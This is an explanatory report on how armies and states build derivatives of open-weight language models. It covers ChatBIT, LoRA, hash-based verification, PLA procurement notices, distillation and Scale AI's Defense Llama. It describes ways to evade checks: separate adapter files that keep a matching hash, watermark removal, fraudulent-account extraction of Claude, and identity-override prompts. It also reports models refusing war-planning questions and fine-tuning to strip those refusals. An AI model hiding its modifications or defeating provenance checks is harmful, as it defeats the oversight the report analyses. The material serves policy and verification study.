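# Military and State-Built Derivatives of Open-Weight AI Models

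## How a published model becomes a military one, and what can be verified at release

*Large language model-driven open-source intelligence cognition* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents ChatBIT, a chatbot for military intelligence work. The researchers came from two Beijing universities and two institutes of the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of China's People's Liberation Army (PLA). They built ChatBIT by further training a 13-billion-parameter Llama, a language model that the American company Meta had released, on about 100,000 dialogue records collected online.

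The same route is open to any army or government. Once a developer publishes a model's trained parameters, a state can copy them, adapt them with its own data and run the result on a network that no outsider can reach. The US Department of Defense has worked with American companies to explore uses similar to China's, as Annemarie Mugisa Acen notes in *ChatBIT and the Militarisation of Open-Source AI* (2025), a commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore. What outsiders can know about such a model, and who is answerable for it, depends a good deal on how it is made.

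### Weights and open-weight release

A language model takes in text and computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Most of the computation consists of multiplying lists of numbers by large matrices (tables of numbers). The entries in those matrices are the model's weights, or parameters. They start out random, and training adjusts them in small steps so that the model gives more probability to the token that came next in a huge body of text. When training ends, the weights stay fixed, and they contain whatever the model has learned.

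Good weights take far more computing power to produce than to use. *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023), the paper that introduced Meta's models, reports that training the largest one took about 21 days on 2,048 data-centre chips. The 13-billion-parameter version runs on a single chip.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, whatever its licence terms. It is not necessarily open source, because the developer often keeps the training data and training code. Anyone with a copy can run it offline, and the developer cannot monitor, update or recall it. When a company instead serves a model from its own computers, every request passes through its systems. A state does not need to start from an American model. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) describes widespread adoption of Chinese open-weight models around the world.

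### Fine-tuning, distillation and a worked example

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of data. It starts from the published weights instead of random ones, so the model already has grammar and general knowledge, and the new data only need to cover the speciality. The published model is called the base model, and the result is a derivative. Developers can also make a derivative by combining the weights of two models (merging), deleting weights that matter little (pruning) or storing each weight with fewer bits (compression).

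In distillation, the builder puts questions to one model, collects the answers and trains another model on them. The builder doesn't need the first model's weights, and the second model need not contain any of them. A distilled model may therefore behave much like the first model without being a derivative in the sense used here, so a rule that covers copies of weights is hard to apply to it.

Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight, which takes a lot of memory. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is the popular way to use less. In *PRC Adapts Meta’s Llama for Military and Security AI Applications*, Cheung (2024) calls LoRA a crucial strategy among Chinese researchers for customising Llama, citing the ChatBIT paper.

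A 13-billion-parameter Llama has 40 layers of width 5,120. A typical weight matrix, W₀, in its attention mechanism (the part of a layer that lets each token draw on earlier ones) therefore has 5,120 rows and 5,120 columns, or about 26.2 million entries. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) describes a method for adapting a model with matrices like this one.

1. Freeze W₀, so that training cannot touch it.
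2. Put two thin matrices beside it: B, with 5,120 rows and 16 columns, and A, with 16 rows and 5,120 columns. The 16 is the rank, which the modifier chooses.
3. Multiply B by A. The product has the same shape as W₀, so the two can work side by side: for an input x, the layer now computes W₀x + BAx.
4. Set B to zero at the start. The product BA is then zero as well, and the model behaves exactly like the published one.
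5. Train on the new data, adjusting only A and B.

A and B have 5,120 × 16 = 81,920 entries each. If the modifier adapts two matrices in every layer, the total is

40 × 2 × 2 × 5,120 × 16 = 13,107,200,

or about 13.1 million trained parameters, 0.1% of the model. At two bytes per number that is a file of some 26 megabytes, against 26 gigabytes for the base. (Some accounts give ChatBIT's base as the later Llama 2. The sum does not change, since *Is Bigger and Deeper Always Better?* (2023) lists the same depth and width for the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2.)

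Hu and colleagues conjectured that so few numbers are enough because the change a model needs in order to learn a new task can be expressed as a low-rank matrix, which takes few numbers to describe. Their experiments supported this, with LoRA matching or beating full fine-tuning on four families of language model. On GPT-3, a model of 175 billion parameters, they cut the file required for each new task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. A hundred specialised versions would take up about 354 gigabytes, including the base model, compared with 35 terabytes for a hundred full copies. An army could therefore store one base model and a separate add-on for every staff section.

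The 0.1% figure covers only the numbers that training adjusts. The product BA generally has a non-zero value in every position, so adding it to W₀ changes the whole matrix. Across 80 matrices, that comes to about 2.1 billion weights, or 16% of the model. Neither percentage measures how much the model's behaviour has changed.

### What can be verified about a release

Verifying a claim about a model means checking it against evidence that doesn't depend on trusting whoever made the claim. There are three kinds of claims to verify about a newly published model, and they vary greatly in difficulty: that a given file is the one the developer published, that the model behaves in a certain way, and that the developer trained it in a certain way.

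**Identity** is the easiest property to verify, because developers can use cryptographic hashes. A hash function turns a file of almost any size into a short string called a digest, which is 256 bits long for the widely used SHA-256. According to NIST's *Secure Hash Standard (SHS)* (2012), the US government's specification, any change to the input will very probably change the digest, and nobody can feasibly construct two different inputs with the same digest. A user who has downloaded 26 gigabytes of weights can compute their digest and compare it with the one the developer posted. If the digests match, the files are the same.

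Developers can add a digital signature, which ties the digest to whoever holds a particular secret key. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a common format in which one signature covers a list of all the model's files, each with its hash. NVIDIA signs each version of its models this way. These signatures depend on cryptography, and Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced on 5 December that they had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms, so the public cannot yet tell whether the weaknesses affect model signing.

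Even a perfect hash is of little use once someone modifies the model, because changing a single bit changes the digest. Full fine-tuning rewrites the weights, and so does LoRA if the modifier adds BA into W₀ and saves the result. The digest also doesn't show how much the file has changed. A harmless conversion to a more compact number format produces a mismatch, just as a month of retraining on targeting data does. From a mismatch, the checker can tell that the file is not the published one, but not whether it was derived from it.

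A modifier can also leave W₀ unchanged and keep A and B in a separate file, which the software loads alongside the base file. The base file then still matches its published hash, even though the model answering questions has been modified. To detect this, an inspector would have to hash everything the system loads and be sure that nothing was missed.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) distinguishes checking whether two models are the same from checking whether one is a derivative of the other with only a few changes. Comparing hashes can settle the first question. The second is harder, and the paper proposes secure audit trails, which are tamper-resistant logs of every change. This only works if whoever modifies the model keeps the log. Without one, an investigator has to rely on provenance tests, which look for statistical signs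 of descent.

**Behaviour.** Open weights make a model's behaviour easier to check. Anyone can test the published model, or fine-tune it to see what it could be made to do, without asking permission, and others can repeat the work on a file with the same digest. By contrast, Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* that users of a cloud model have no guarantee that the intended model produced the answers. Tests of open models can still miss abilities that the testers fail to draw out, and the results apply only to the version tested. Scher and Thiergart note that AI companies often alter a model between outside testing and release, so the gap between the tested model and the one in use is not unique to armies.

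The published file helps least in verifying how a model was trained. Touvron and colleagues report that 67% of Llama's training data came from CommonCrawl, a large collection of web pages, but someone who has the weights cannot read that figure directly from them.

Checking such a claim requires records from the developer. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) propose that the developer provide a transcript containing the training data, the code, and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at intervals. The verifier then retrains a few stretches between checkpoints and compares the results. Small hardware variations mean that no two training runs end in the same weights, so the verifier has to allow a margin. Another test, which needs less computation, relies on the fact that a model temporarily fits data it has just seen unusually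 well. If the developer used a batch of data at the stated point, the next checkpoint should fit that batch unusually well. The checks can add as little as 1.3% to the computation used in the original run, but Choi and colleagues say they are not provably robust.

Cryptographic proofs could show how a model was trained while keeping the data confidential. In one scheme, ZkAudit, the developer commits to a dataset and a set of weights, proves that training on the dataset produced the weights, and later answers auditors' questions. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), the survey that describes ZkAudit, training is substantially harder to prove than the computation of a model's answers. *OVIG* (2026), which proposes a replay method that needs less computation, likewise describes current proof systems as computationally demanding and hard to deploy for routine training of large models.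 All of these methods need the developer to take part.

### Two questions about descendants

Suppose a laboratory finds that a base model gives no useful help with designing a nerve agent, or that it refuses to select targets for a strike. An army then fine-tunes the model and discloses neither the data nor the new weights. Whether the finding applies to the derivative depends on the kind of finding and on how much is known about the change. LoRA doesn't change the number of layers or their width, so a finding about those carries over. A finding about refusals is much less secure, because refusal is a product of training and more training can undo it.

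The other question is legal. A user may owe a duty regarding the base model under a licence, a developer under a statute, or a state under a treaty. Does anyone then owe a duty regarding a derivative because it descends from that model, and if so, is it the original developer, the downstream modifier (whoever changed the model) or the state that runs the derivative? This question is separate from the one about evidence, because a legislature could bind every descendant of a model even if tests of the original did not help predict how its descendants behave. But a duty based on descent is hard to enforce unless someone can show descent, and a hash cannot do that after the first modification.

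### Why a military derivative is a hard case

Outsiders can usually trace a civilian derivative to its base model. A hobbyist who fine-tunes Llama and posts the result will usually name the base model, and anyone who doubts it can download both models and compare their weights. A military builder has strong reasons to withhold both the base model's name and the derivative's weights.

The fine-tuning data are likely to be secret. Cheung lists collections built from classified documents and real-time operational data among the materials that Chinese researchers have used to adapt Llama for military and security work. ChatBIT's data were not secret, since its builders gathered them online. An outside tester who lacks the data cannot repeat the fine-tuning on a fresh copy of the base model, and may not know which new abilities to test for.

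When a model runs on a closed network, outsiders cannot hash its files or query it, so they rely on indirect evidence. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China's Military AI Wish List*, studied thousands of requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. *Artificial Eyes* (Haver, 2025) concludes that the PLA and China's defence industry have "very likely" used open-source and proprietary models, some of them foreign, to build intelligence tools. Such sources are reasonable evidence of what an army wants and probably has, but not of the weights of any particular model.

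Finally, the owner is a state. Meta's terms forbade military use, and the company told Reuters that any use of its models by the PLA was unauthorised. But Pomfret and Pang (2024), in *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*, note that Meta has limited ways of enforcing those terms because the models are public. Governments can hardly rely on one another's word either. Scher and Thiergart expect that trusted outside evaluation will almost certainly require the developer to participate, though not to be honest, and they doubt that existing chips are secure enough to keep a well-resourced state from cheating. They also recommend building AI data centres away from sensitive military installations so that inspectors can enter the data centres without seeing the installations, but that separation is not possible for a model that an army runs on its own classified network.

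## Chinese military models built on Llama, DeepSeek and Qwen

Most of the public evidence about the PLA's use of open-weight models comes from Chinese research papers and military procurement notices. These documents are good evidence of what experiments researchers have run and what the military wants to buy, but they don't show that any unit has a working system in service. Much of the press coverage has blurred this distinction.

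### ChatBIT

Six people wrote the ChatBIT paper. Three of them, including the lead author Zhang Huaping, worked at Beijing Institute of Technology, whose initials presumably gave the model its name. A fourth, Wei Shunping, worked at Minzu University. The other two, Geng Guotong and Li Weiwei, worked at the Academy of Military Science, Geng in its Military Science Information Research Center and Li in its National Innovation Institute of Defense Technology. Cheung attributes ChatBIT to the academy's researchers, which understates the universities' role. Zhang and colleagues list one grant, from Beijing's municipal natural science foundation, a civilian funder, but the journal that published their paper belongs to the PLA's National University of Defense Technology.

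Zhang and colleagues wanted to reduce hallucination, the tendency of language models to state falsehoods fluently. They judged existing models too unreliable for open-source intelligence, intelligence work that uses public material such as news reports and journals. So they fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter Llama on their roughly 100,000 records and compared it with Vicuna-13B, a general-purpose chatbot that American university researchers had made from a Llama of the same size. Because the two models were the same size and were built on the same or closely related base models, most of any difference between them should come from the fine-tuning.

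They scored both models with BLEU and ROUGE, two measures that compare a model's answer with a reference answer by counting the words and phrases they share. BLEU comes from machine translation and measures precision. For each length n from one to four words, let pₙ be the share of the n-word strings in the model's answer that also occur in the reference. Then

BLEU = b × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4),

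where b is a penalty factor that falls below 1 when the answer is shorter than the reference. (Without it, a model could score well by giving a few safe words.) ROUGE comes from the evaluation of summaries and puts the emphasis on recall, the share of the reference that turns up in the answer. ROUGE-1 counts single words and ROUGE-2 counts pairs of adjacent words. ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed.

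If the reference answer is "The laboratory does research for the US Army", a model that answers "The laboratory does research for the US Navy" is wrong but scores highly. Its answer matches seven of the eight words, six of the seven word pairs, five of the six triples and four of the five four-word strings. On a scale of 0 to 100, that gives a ROUGE-1 score of 87.5, a ROUGE-2 score of about 86 and a BLEU score of about 84 (the fourth root of 7/8 × 6/7 × 5/6 × 4/5). A model that answers "Its scientists help American soldiers get better equipment" is roughly right but scores zero on all three measures, because its answer shares no word with the reference.

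ChatBIT modestly outscored Vicuna, by 2.39 points on BLEU, 3.21 on ROUGE-1, 2.26 on ROUGE-2 and 1.59 on ROUGE-L. Fine-tuning on military dialogues teaches a model the phrasing and length of the answers as well as the facts in them, so if the reference answers had a similar style, the style alone would raise all four scores. Zhang and colleagues conclude that ChatBIT gives more accurate and reliable information, which is compatible with these scores, but the scores don't measure accuracy or reliability.

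Asked a sample question about the US Army Research Laboratory, ChatBIT described its work on AI, cybersecurity and drones, while Vicuna answered incorrectly. The researchers also asked both models to explain how a weapon's "combat power contribution rate" relates to combat effectiveness, two measures that analysts use to evaluate weapons. ChatBIT gave a detailed account and Vicuna a superficial one. According to Cheung, the researchers argue that such results show ChatBIT is ready for use in military question answering, situational analysis and operational support. But two examples that the developers chose themselves are weak evidence for that claim. Both questions can also be answered from a reference book, so they reveal little about how the model would handle conflicting reports arriving in real time.

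Some press reports, including Tom's Hardware's *Chinese researchers build military AI using Meta's open source Llama model*, mistakenly applied a figure for Vicuna to ChatBIT, putting it at around 90% of the performance of OpenAI's GPT-4. Pomfret and Pang had written that ChatBIT outperformed some other models that were roughly 90% as capable as GPT-4, and Cheung's account shows that this referred to Vicuna-13B. LMSYS, the group that made Vicuna, had originally compared it with ChatGPT, announcing in March 2023 that it reached about 90% of ChatGPT's quality, with GPT-4 judging the answers. ChatBIT beat Vicuna by two or three points of word overlap on military questions, which doesn't show how it compares with GPT-4.

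Accounts also differ on which version of Llama the researchers started from. One copy of Pomfret and Pang's article names Llama 2 13B, and another names an earlier Llama 13B. Cheung and the RSIS commentary both name Llama 2. Zhang and colleagues themselves give the base as "LLaMA-13B", the spelling Meta used for its first release, and the technology news site SiliconANGLE (2024) places the base model in that release.

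The accounts that favour Llama 2 as the base model contain details that fit only its predecessor. Pomfret and Pang date the model to February 2023, when Meta released the first Llama; Llama 2 followed in July. Cheung cites the paper that introduced the first Llama and puts the training corpus at one trillion tokens, but Meta trained Llama 2 on about two trillion. The first Llama is therefore much more likely to be the base model. This has some legal relevance because Meta released the two under different terms.

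Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, questioned what ChatBIT's researchers had achieved, telling Reuters that their 100,000 records were "a drop in the ocean" compared with the trillions of tokens used to train most models. The comparison is not quite fair, because those trillions of tokens are used to train a base model, while the 100,000 records were used for fine-tuning, which can be done with less data. LMSYS fine-tuned Vicuna on about 70,000 conversations. Pineau's doubt about ChatBIT's capability is still reasonable, because fine-tuning on this scale can teach a model a subject's vocabulary and many facts without making it much better at reasoning. Meta was also right that the base model was an outdated version by late 2024.

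Pomfret and Pang could not establish whether the PLA had put ChatBIT into service. Its developers wrote that they would explore using it for strategic planning, simulation training and command decision-making in future, so it presumably did none of these in 2024. China's defence ministry, the researchers and their institutes did not reply to Reuters. ChatBIT is strong evidence that people inside PLA institutes were fine-tuning an American model for military work, but it is not evidence that an intelligence officer has ever relied on one.

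### Jamming and simulated forces

Two studies from the Chinese arms industry used language models for more than answering questions. In the first, from October 2024, researchers at the Aviation Industry Corporation of China (AVIC), a state-owned aircraft maker, used Llama 2 to help an aircraft jam the radar of an enemy trying to shoot it down.

They used Llama 2 to set the broad parameters for disrupting the radar, then a reinforcement-learning agent to make second-by-second adjustments. Such an agent is a program that tries actions in a simulator, receives a numerical reward for each and gradually shifts towards the actions with higher rewards. Cheung reports that adding Llama 2 raised the reward scores by about 25–31% in one simulation.

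The designers of a simulation choose the formula for the reward, so a 25% rise in reward doesn't mean that 25% more aircraft would survive. A simulated radar also may not react as a real operator would. Cheung interprets the result as more successful jamming and fewer wasted actions, which is fair for the simulator.

It is less clear how much of Llama would end up in an aircraft. Cheung cites the study in describing direct preference optimisation, a form of fine-tuning in which developers show a model a better and a worse answer to the same question and adjust its weights to make the better one more likely. If AVIC's researchers did this, they made a derivative of Llama. But the study's title describes language models driving the training of a jamming strategy. The finished jammer could run a small agent that was trained with Llama's help but contains none of its weights, in which case inspecting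 the jammer would not reveal that Llama was used.

Researchers at an institute under China North Industries Group (NORINCO), a US-sanctioned arms manufacturer, presented the second study at a systems engineering conference in August 2024. They wanted to improve computer-generated forces, the software-controlled units in training simulations. These units have traditionally followed fixed scripts, so soldiers who train against them can learn to predict what they will do.

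In the NORINCO design, a language model such as Llama 2 receives a description of the terrain and the enemy's movements, chooses goals for the simulated force, and writes varied scripts for individual units to follow. Cheung reproduces a diagram of a training loop for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, the largest in that family, and describes how human feedback is used to make the units' decisions and manner more realistic. Cheung cites no measured gain, so the work counts as a design with some experimental backing. It would be useful to an army even with a mediocre model, because a bad decision by a simulated tank does no real damage.

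Cheung also describes work by Chinese police researchers on Llama-based models that would summarise incident reports, classify events and help officers set priorities. One study was in Yueqing, a city in Zhejiang province. Like ChatBIT, these would be state-built derivatives, and the evidence for them comes from research literature.

### The move to Chinese base models

According to Cheung, Chinese researchers complained that Llama's training data were too general for military purposes and contained too little Chinese. They soon had strong Chinese alternatives. Luong (2026) found in *Two Loops*, a paper for a US congressional commission on China, that most Chinese laboratories now publish their weights and that they have narrowed the gap with the best Western language models. By March 2026, Alibaba's Qwen models had more than 100,000 derivatives on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing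 models.

The Chinese military's procurement notices show its interest in these models. The US House Select Committee on China and the House Homeland Security Committee examined such notices for a joint report in November 2026. The Indian news agency IANS summarised the notices in *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026).

| Date of notice | Models named | What the buyer wanted |
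|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | GLM, from the Beijing company Zhipu | Models on a military office network, with room for local adaptation |
| January 2026 | Qwen and DeepSeek | Servers for an "intelligent command information system", able to support development work with both |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek, Qwen, Moonshot AI's Kimi and MiniMax | All four on an internal military network with no internet access, for writing software and building AI agents |
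| 2 July 2026 | DeepSeek or Qwen | A local system to help write and check medical records and assist with clinical decisions |
| 10 July 2026 | DeepSeek | A cyber range, where personnel practise on computer systems, with support for "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration" |

These five documents show what buyers wanted, but none shows that a supplier delivered anything. The May document was only a request for comments. The House committees identified no live operation in which the Chinese military had used DeepSeek. Still, a tender is in one way better evidence than a paper, because researchers publish partly to advance their careers and many experiments lead nowhere, whereas a buyer who writes a specification for servers probably intends to buy them.

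It is fairly clear that by 2026 military buyers were asking for Chinese models by name and considered them good enough for command systems and cyber training. The notices are not enough to show that the PLA abandoned Llama for these models, however. The request for GLM dates from October 2024, the same month as the AVIC jamming paper, so the two lines of work overlapped. Journals are slow, so a paper from 2024 may describe choices made in 2023, when Llama had fewer rivals. The notices are also a selective sample, because the House committees were investigating American companies' use of Chinese models and had little reason to look for Chinese tenders that named an American one.

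It is also uncertain how many of these systems would be derivatives. In IANS's summary, only one of the five notices, the one for GLM, mentions adapting the model, although "development work" in the January notice may well include fine-tuning. An army that runs DeepSeek unchanged is using the published weights, so outside tests of the published model also apply to the army's copy, though not to the prompts, data and software around it.

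Some military researchers only prompt existing models. In *Research on Swarm Operations Decision-Making based on Large Language Models*, Zou, Ding and colleagues gave general-purpose models, including GPT and DeepSeek, a written description of a simulated battlefield and translated the replies into orders for a swarm. The researchers' institutions included Zhejiang University and AVIC's aircraft design institute in Chengdu. They compared the method with optimisation and machine-learning algorithms and judged it feasible and effective. The experiment is at least as military in purpose as ChatBIT, but the researchers didn't change any weights, so there is no derivative to trace.

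*Review of military applications of foundation model technology* (Gao, Shen and Ji, 2024) describes Tianji, a defence-sector model from the Chinese company Yuanting, but does not identify the base model. The base could be Llama, a Chinese open-weight model or one Yuanting built itself. Yuanting fine-tuned it on military terminology, battlefield maps, doctrine, regulations and records of exercises, then trained it further with reinforcement learning.

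The PLA requests that Probasco and colleagues studied at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) far outnumber the House committees' examples, but they date from before DeepSeek and Qwen became as prominent as they are now. In the study for the threat-intelligence company Recorded Future, Haver's "very likely" means a probability of 80–95% on the scale that US intelligence agencies use. That seems about right for the claim that the PLA has intelligence tools of this kind in some form, but it doesn't apply to how many there are or whether intelligence staff depend on them.

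An earlier CSET paper counted 370 Chinese institutions whose researchers had published on general artificial intelligence. William Hannas, CSET's lead analyst, told Reuters in 2024 that he saw no way to keep China out of the "cookie jar". The later notices strengthen his point, because a military that can choose among four domestic model families would lose little if every American developer stopped publishing weights.

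The House committees also reported that people associated with the 1st Bureau of the PLA's Cyberspace Force had visited Zhipu's headquarters in Beijing several times, most recently in August 2026. The committees understand the bureau's work to include signals intelligence, cyber espionage and electronic warfare. They had "moderate confidence" that the visits indicated a channel between the bureau and the company, but did not say what the visitors discussed.

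If such a channel exists, it matters more than another tender would. Anyone can download GLM, so the bureau would not need to visit Zhipu to get the weights. It might want an unreleased version, training data or help from Zhipu's engineers, and a model made with any of these could differ from the published one in ways that outsiders would not know to look for. Alternatively, the visitors might have wanted ordinary customer support. The committees note that, according to an American developer, Zhipu's latest open-weight model can build complete cyber exploits (working attacks on software flaws) without human help. That would give a cyber unit a reason to be interested, but it does not show what the unit obtained.

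Two Republican chairmen led the inquiry, and in their foreword they liken Chinese AI to Huawei's telecoms equipment and argue for keeping it out of sensitive American systems. Their report also has a classified annex, which outsiders cannot check. These are reasons to give less weight to the "moderate confidence" about the visits, but not to doubt that the procurement notices exist.

### Distillation from American models

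American companies do not publish the weights of their strongest models, but the PLA can still learn from them by distillation. AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) reports the findings of a Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents. The review drew on over 60 papers that Cheung had analysed for the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute. Reuters checked these and found about two dozen more military-linked cases. Because Jamestown's research and the Reuters review overlap heavily, they should not count as independent confirmations.

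Some of these papers support the headline finding that Chinese military researchers train their own systems on the outputs of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Others describe using distillation to make a large model smaller, which is common engineering practice. Researchers at the National University of Defense Technology shrank an image-processing model to fit on a drone, so that the drone could keep analysing video and supporting targeting decisions after losing contact with its operators. A team at the Academy of Military Science did much the same with a target-recognition model, which it ran on tactical hardware in simulated operations at sea. As Reuters describes them, neither case involved an American language model, so the total of 80 is a poor measure of how often the PLA trains its systems on such models' outputs.

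According to Reuters, researchers at PLA Unit 96941 in Beijing used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to process sensitive military source code. They had it write summaries of software code, then trained a domestic model on the summaries so that the finished system could run entirely inside military networks.

The researchers built their own model so that programmers would not have to send code to an outside company. Sending secret military code to GPT-3.5 to get the summaries would have disclosed that code to OpenAI, so the method makes sense only if they sent harmless code, trained a local model on the replies and kept the sensitive code for the local model.

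The paper's abstract supports the more innocent reading. In *Code summarization based on large model knowledge distillation*, You, Liu and colleagues (2025) write that sending code to an untrusted third party is unacceptable to "many organizations", and they describe training an open-source model on example output from GPT-3.5. The abstract does not mention military code. It closely resembles the abstract of an American paper, *Distilled GPT for Source Code Summarization*, by Su and McMillan (2023) of the University of Notre Dame. Both begin by defining a code summary as a short description in natural language, say that it is usually a single sentence, and then discuss products such as ChatGPT. The PLA researchers may have done little more than reproduce a published civilian method.

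Even the unit's identity is uncertain. Reuters calls it a military intelligence and cyber-warfare unit, but *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* (Cheung, 2026) suggests it may belong to the Rocket Force, which runs China's land-based missiles, because the PLA reserves unit numbers beginning with 96 for that service. It seems well established that You and colleagues worked for a PLA unit and trained a small model to summarise code almost as well as GPT-3.5. They reported no significant difference between the two models in accuracy, completeness or concision. If the open-source model they trained already existed, the result was a derivative of that model as well as a product of distillation.

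Other cases vary in their ties to the military. Researchers at the North University of China, which has close links with the weapons industry, used Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku to generate training data for a text classifier that they proposed using to monitor and moderate social media. A team at Xidian University worked with a counterterrorism laboratory of the People's Armed Police, a paramilitary force. They collected eight answers to each question from OpenAI's InstructGPT, corrected the weaker ones by hand and reported that training on the results greatly improved their own model. Cheung also describes PLA-affiliated research on removing watermarks, which are statistical patterns that developers can hide in a model's outputs and that may carry over to models trained on those outputs. If such methods work, distillation will become harder to detect.

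Cheung's references for three of these 2026 claims seem to be mixed up. The note for the watermark research cites a paper on classifying text with limited hardware, the note for the Claude classifier cites one on attacks against military command systems, and the note for a claim about such attacks cites a paper on watermarks. This looks like an editing mistake and does not make the claims false, but readers who want to check them will have to match the papers to the claims themselves.

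Several experts quoted in the coverage are cautious about how much distillation achieves. In ChinaTechNews' *Chinese military used OpenAI, Anthropic AI outputs to train their defence systems* (2026), Trevor Koverko, co-founder of the AI data company Sapien, describes it as a way to move "selected capabilities" into a cheaper system under local control, and says that distilled models remain weaker than the models they learn from. A small model may imitate GPT-3.5 very well on one task, such as summarising code, without improving on any others. Cheung calls distillation's role in Chinese AI important but "not decisive".

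Chinese journals take one to two years to publish, so the experiments used American models from 2023 and 2024. Cheung therefore treats them as a minimum for present Chinese capabilities. That is plausible for what researchers know how to do, but weaker for military systems, because an experiment that led nowhere isn't evidence of what is in service. Anthropic also warns that a distilled model may not keep the original's safeguards, though a military user would presumably want some of them removed anyway.

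The largest alleged case involves a company rather than the PLA. Reuters reported in June 2026 that Anthropic had accused operators linked to Alibaba and its Qwen division of extracting Claude's abilities through nearly 25,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic counted more than 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. That averages about 640,000 a day, but only about 26 per account. A busy programmer might generate as many, so monitoring individual accounts for heavy use would miss most of the activity.

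If Anthropic is right, the PLA could gain Claude's abilities through Qwen without opening a Claude account, because Alibaba publishes weights for many Qwen models and the procurement notices specify Qwen. The allegation is one company's unproven account of a competitor, and neither Anthropic nor the House committees have traced the exchanges to a particular Qwen model on a military network.

China rejects the American accusations, saying that Washington is practising AI "hegemonism" and that American firms use similar techniques. Moonshot denies relying on distillation for its Kimi K3 model and credits its own innovations. A centre at Fudan University in Shanghai argues that the campaign against distillation reflects American unease about Chinese progress, especially in open-source models, and amounts to a new round of technology controls. The complaint about double standards has some merit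 because distillation is routine throughout the industry, but it does not rebut a charge of using fraudulent accounts.

Some of the evidence that Chinese models were distilled from American ones comes from Chinese researchers. A team led from the Chinese Academy of Sciences used prompts designed to override Chinese models' stated identities, then asked the models in various ways who they were. Alibaba's Qwen-Max answered that it was Claude, and DeepSeek-V3 answered that OpenAI had created it. Both scored at or near the top of the team's scale of suspected distillation, along with Zhipu's GLM-4-Plus. Such answers suggest distillation but don't prove it, because the web is full of text written by chatbots, and a model could pick up another's name from that text even if its developers never queried Claude or ChatGPT.

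## American, allied and other state models built on published weights

The ChatBIT paper appeared in June 2024, and Reuters first reported on it on 1 November, according to GZERO Media. Three days later Clegg (2024), Meta's president of global affairs, announced in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* that American defence agencies and their contractors could use Llama. On the same day the American company Scale AI demonstrated a military version of Llama that it had developed over the previous year. That work must have started well before the Reuters report, even though Meta's announcement looks like a response to ChatBIT and the report may have affected its timing.

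Meta's 2024 announcement gave US defence agencies and contractors permission to use its Llama models, though anyone, including an army, could already download the weights. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Opens Llama AI Models to US Defense Agencies, Contractors* (2024) describes it as an approval for projects that Meta's acceptable use policy otherwise restricts. Other government bodies whose intended use the licence or policy prohibits can request similar treatment through an email address in Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ*.

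Not all of the 14 partner companies Clegg named had made military derivatives of Llama. Scale AI was the only one he explicitly described as fine-tuning the model. Oracle was using Llama to condense aircraft maintenance documents for technicians, and Lockheed Martin (2024) put it into a text-processing tool that runs on the company's own premises. Either company could have done this with the published weights unchanged.

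Meta extended its permission to Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand in late 2024. In *Strengthening US National Security by Making Llama Available to Key Allies*, Kaplan (2025) announced that Meta was adding France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, NATO and the institutions of the European Union. Kaplan, who succeeded Clegg at Meta, wrote that governments could fine-tune Llama on their own sensitive data and run it at various classification levels, but he did not name any model that an ally had made this way.

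Meta still offers Llama 3 and Llama 4, but Llama is no longer its newest open-weight family. Davison (*Meta launches open AI model*, 2026) reported the August release of Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model small enough to run on a home computer with one graphics card. Its Apache 2.0 licence does not restrict who may use the model or for what purpose, so a military user needs no special approval.

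In October, Meta released a much larger model, described in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). It has 816 billion parameters, of which 42 billion are active at a time. It runs on two desktop computers with a combined terabyte of memory, so an army could run it in an ordinary office with no outside connection. Meta gave it extra safety training and published it under a custom licence. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, notes that the licence includes an acceptable use policy and that Meta's strongest models remain closed.

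### Defense Llama

In 2024, Scale AI announced Defense Llama, a version of Llama 3 for American military planners and intelligence staff. The company trained it on military doctrine, international humanitarian law, and policies that reflect the Defense Department's rules on armed conflict and its ethical principles for AI. The announcement calls this dataset "vast" but does not give its size, the model's parameter count or any test score.

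DefenseScoop's *Scale AI unveils ‘Defense Llama’ large language model for national security users* (2024) explains why the company built Defense Llama. Dan Tadross, who ran Scale AI's federal work, said that models on classified networks still refused some questions about war planning. An officer in an exercise might be told to seek a diplomatic solution. Scale AI fine-tuned Llama on worked examples that drew on the intelligence agencies' style guides. It also used reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgments of answers steer further training, to give the model a suitable tone.

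Tadross showed DefenseScoop how Defense Llama and a commercial model responded to two questions. The first was which munition would destroy a hardened structure with the least damage to a nearby civilian facility, and the second was what tactics Iran had used against coalition forces. Defense Llama answered both at length, while the commercial model declined. The demonstration is reasonable evidence that Scale AI had reduced refusals, but weak evidence that the advice was good, since the seller chose the questions and nobody scored the answers.

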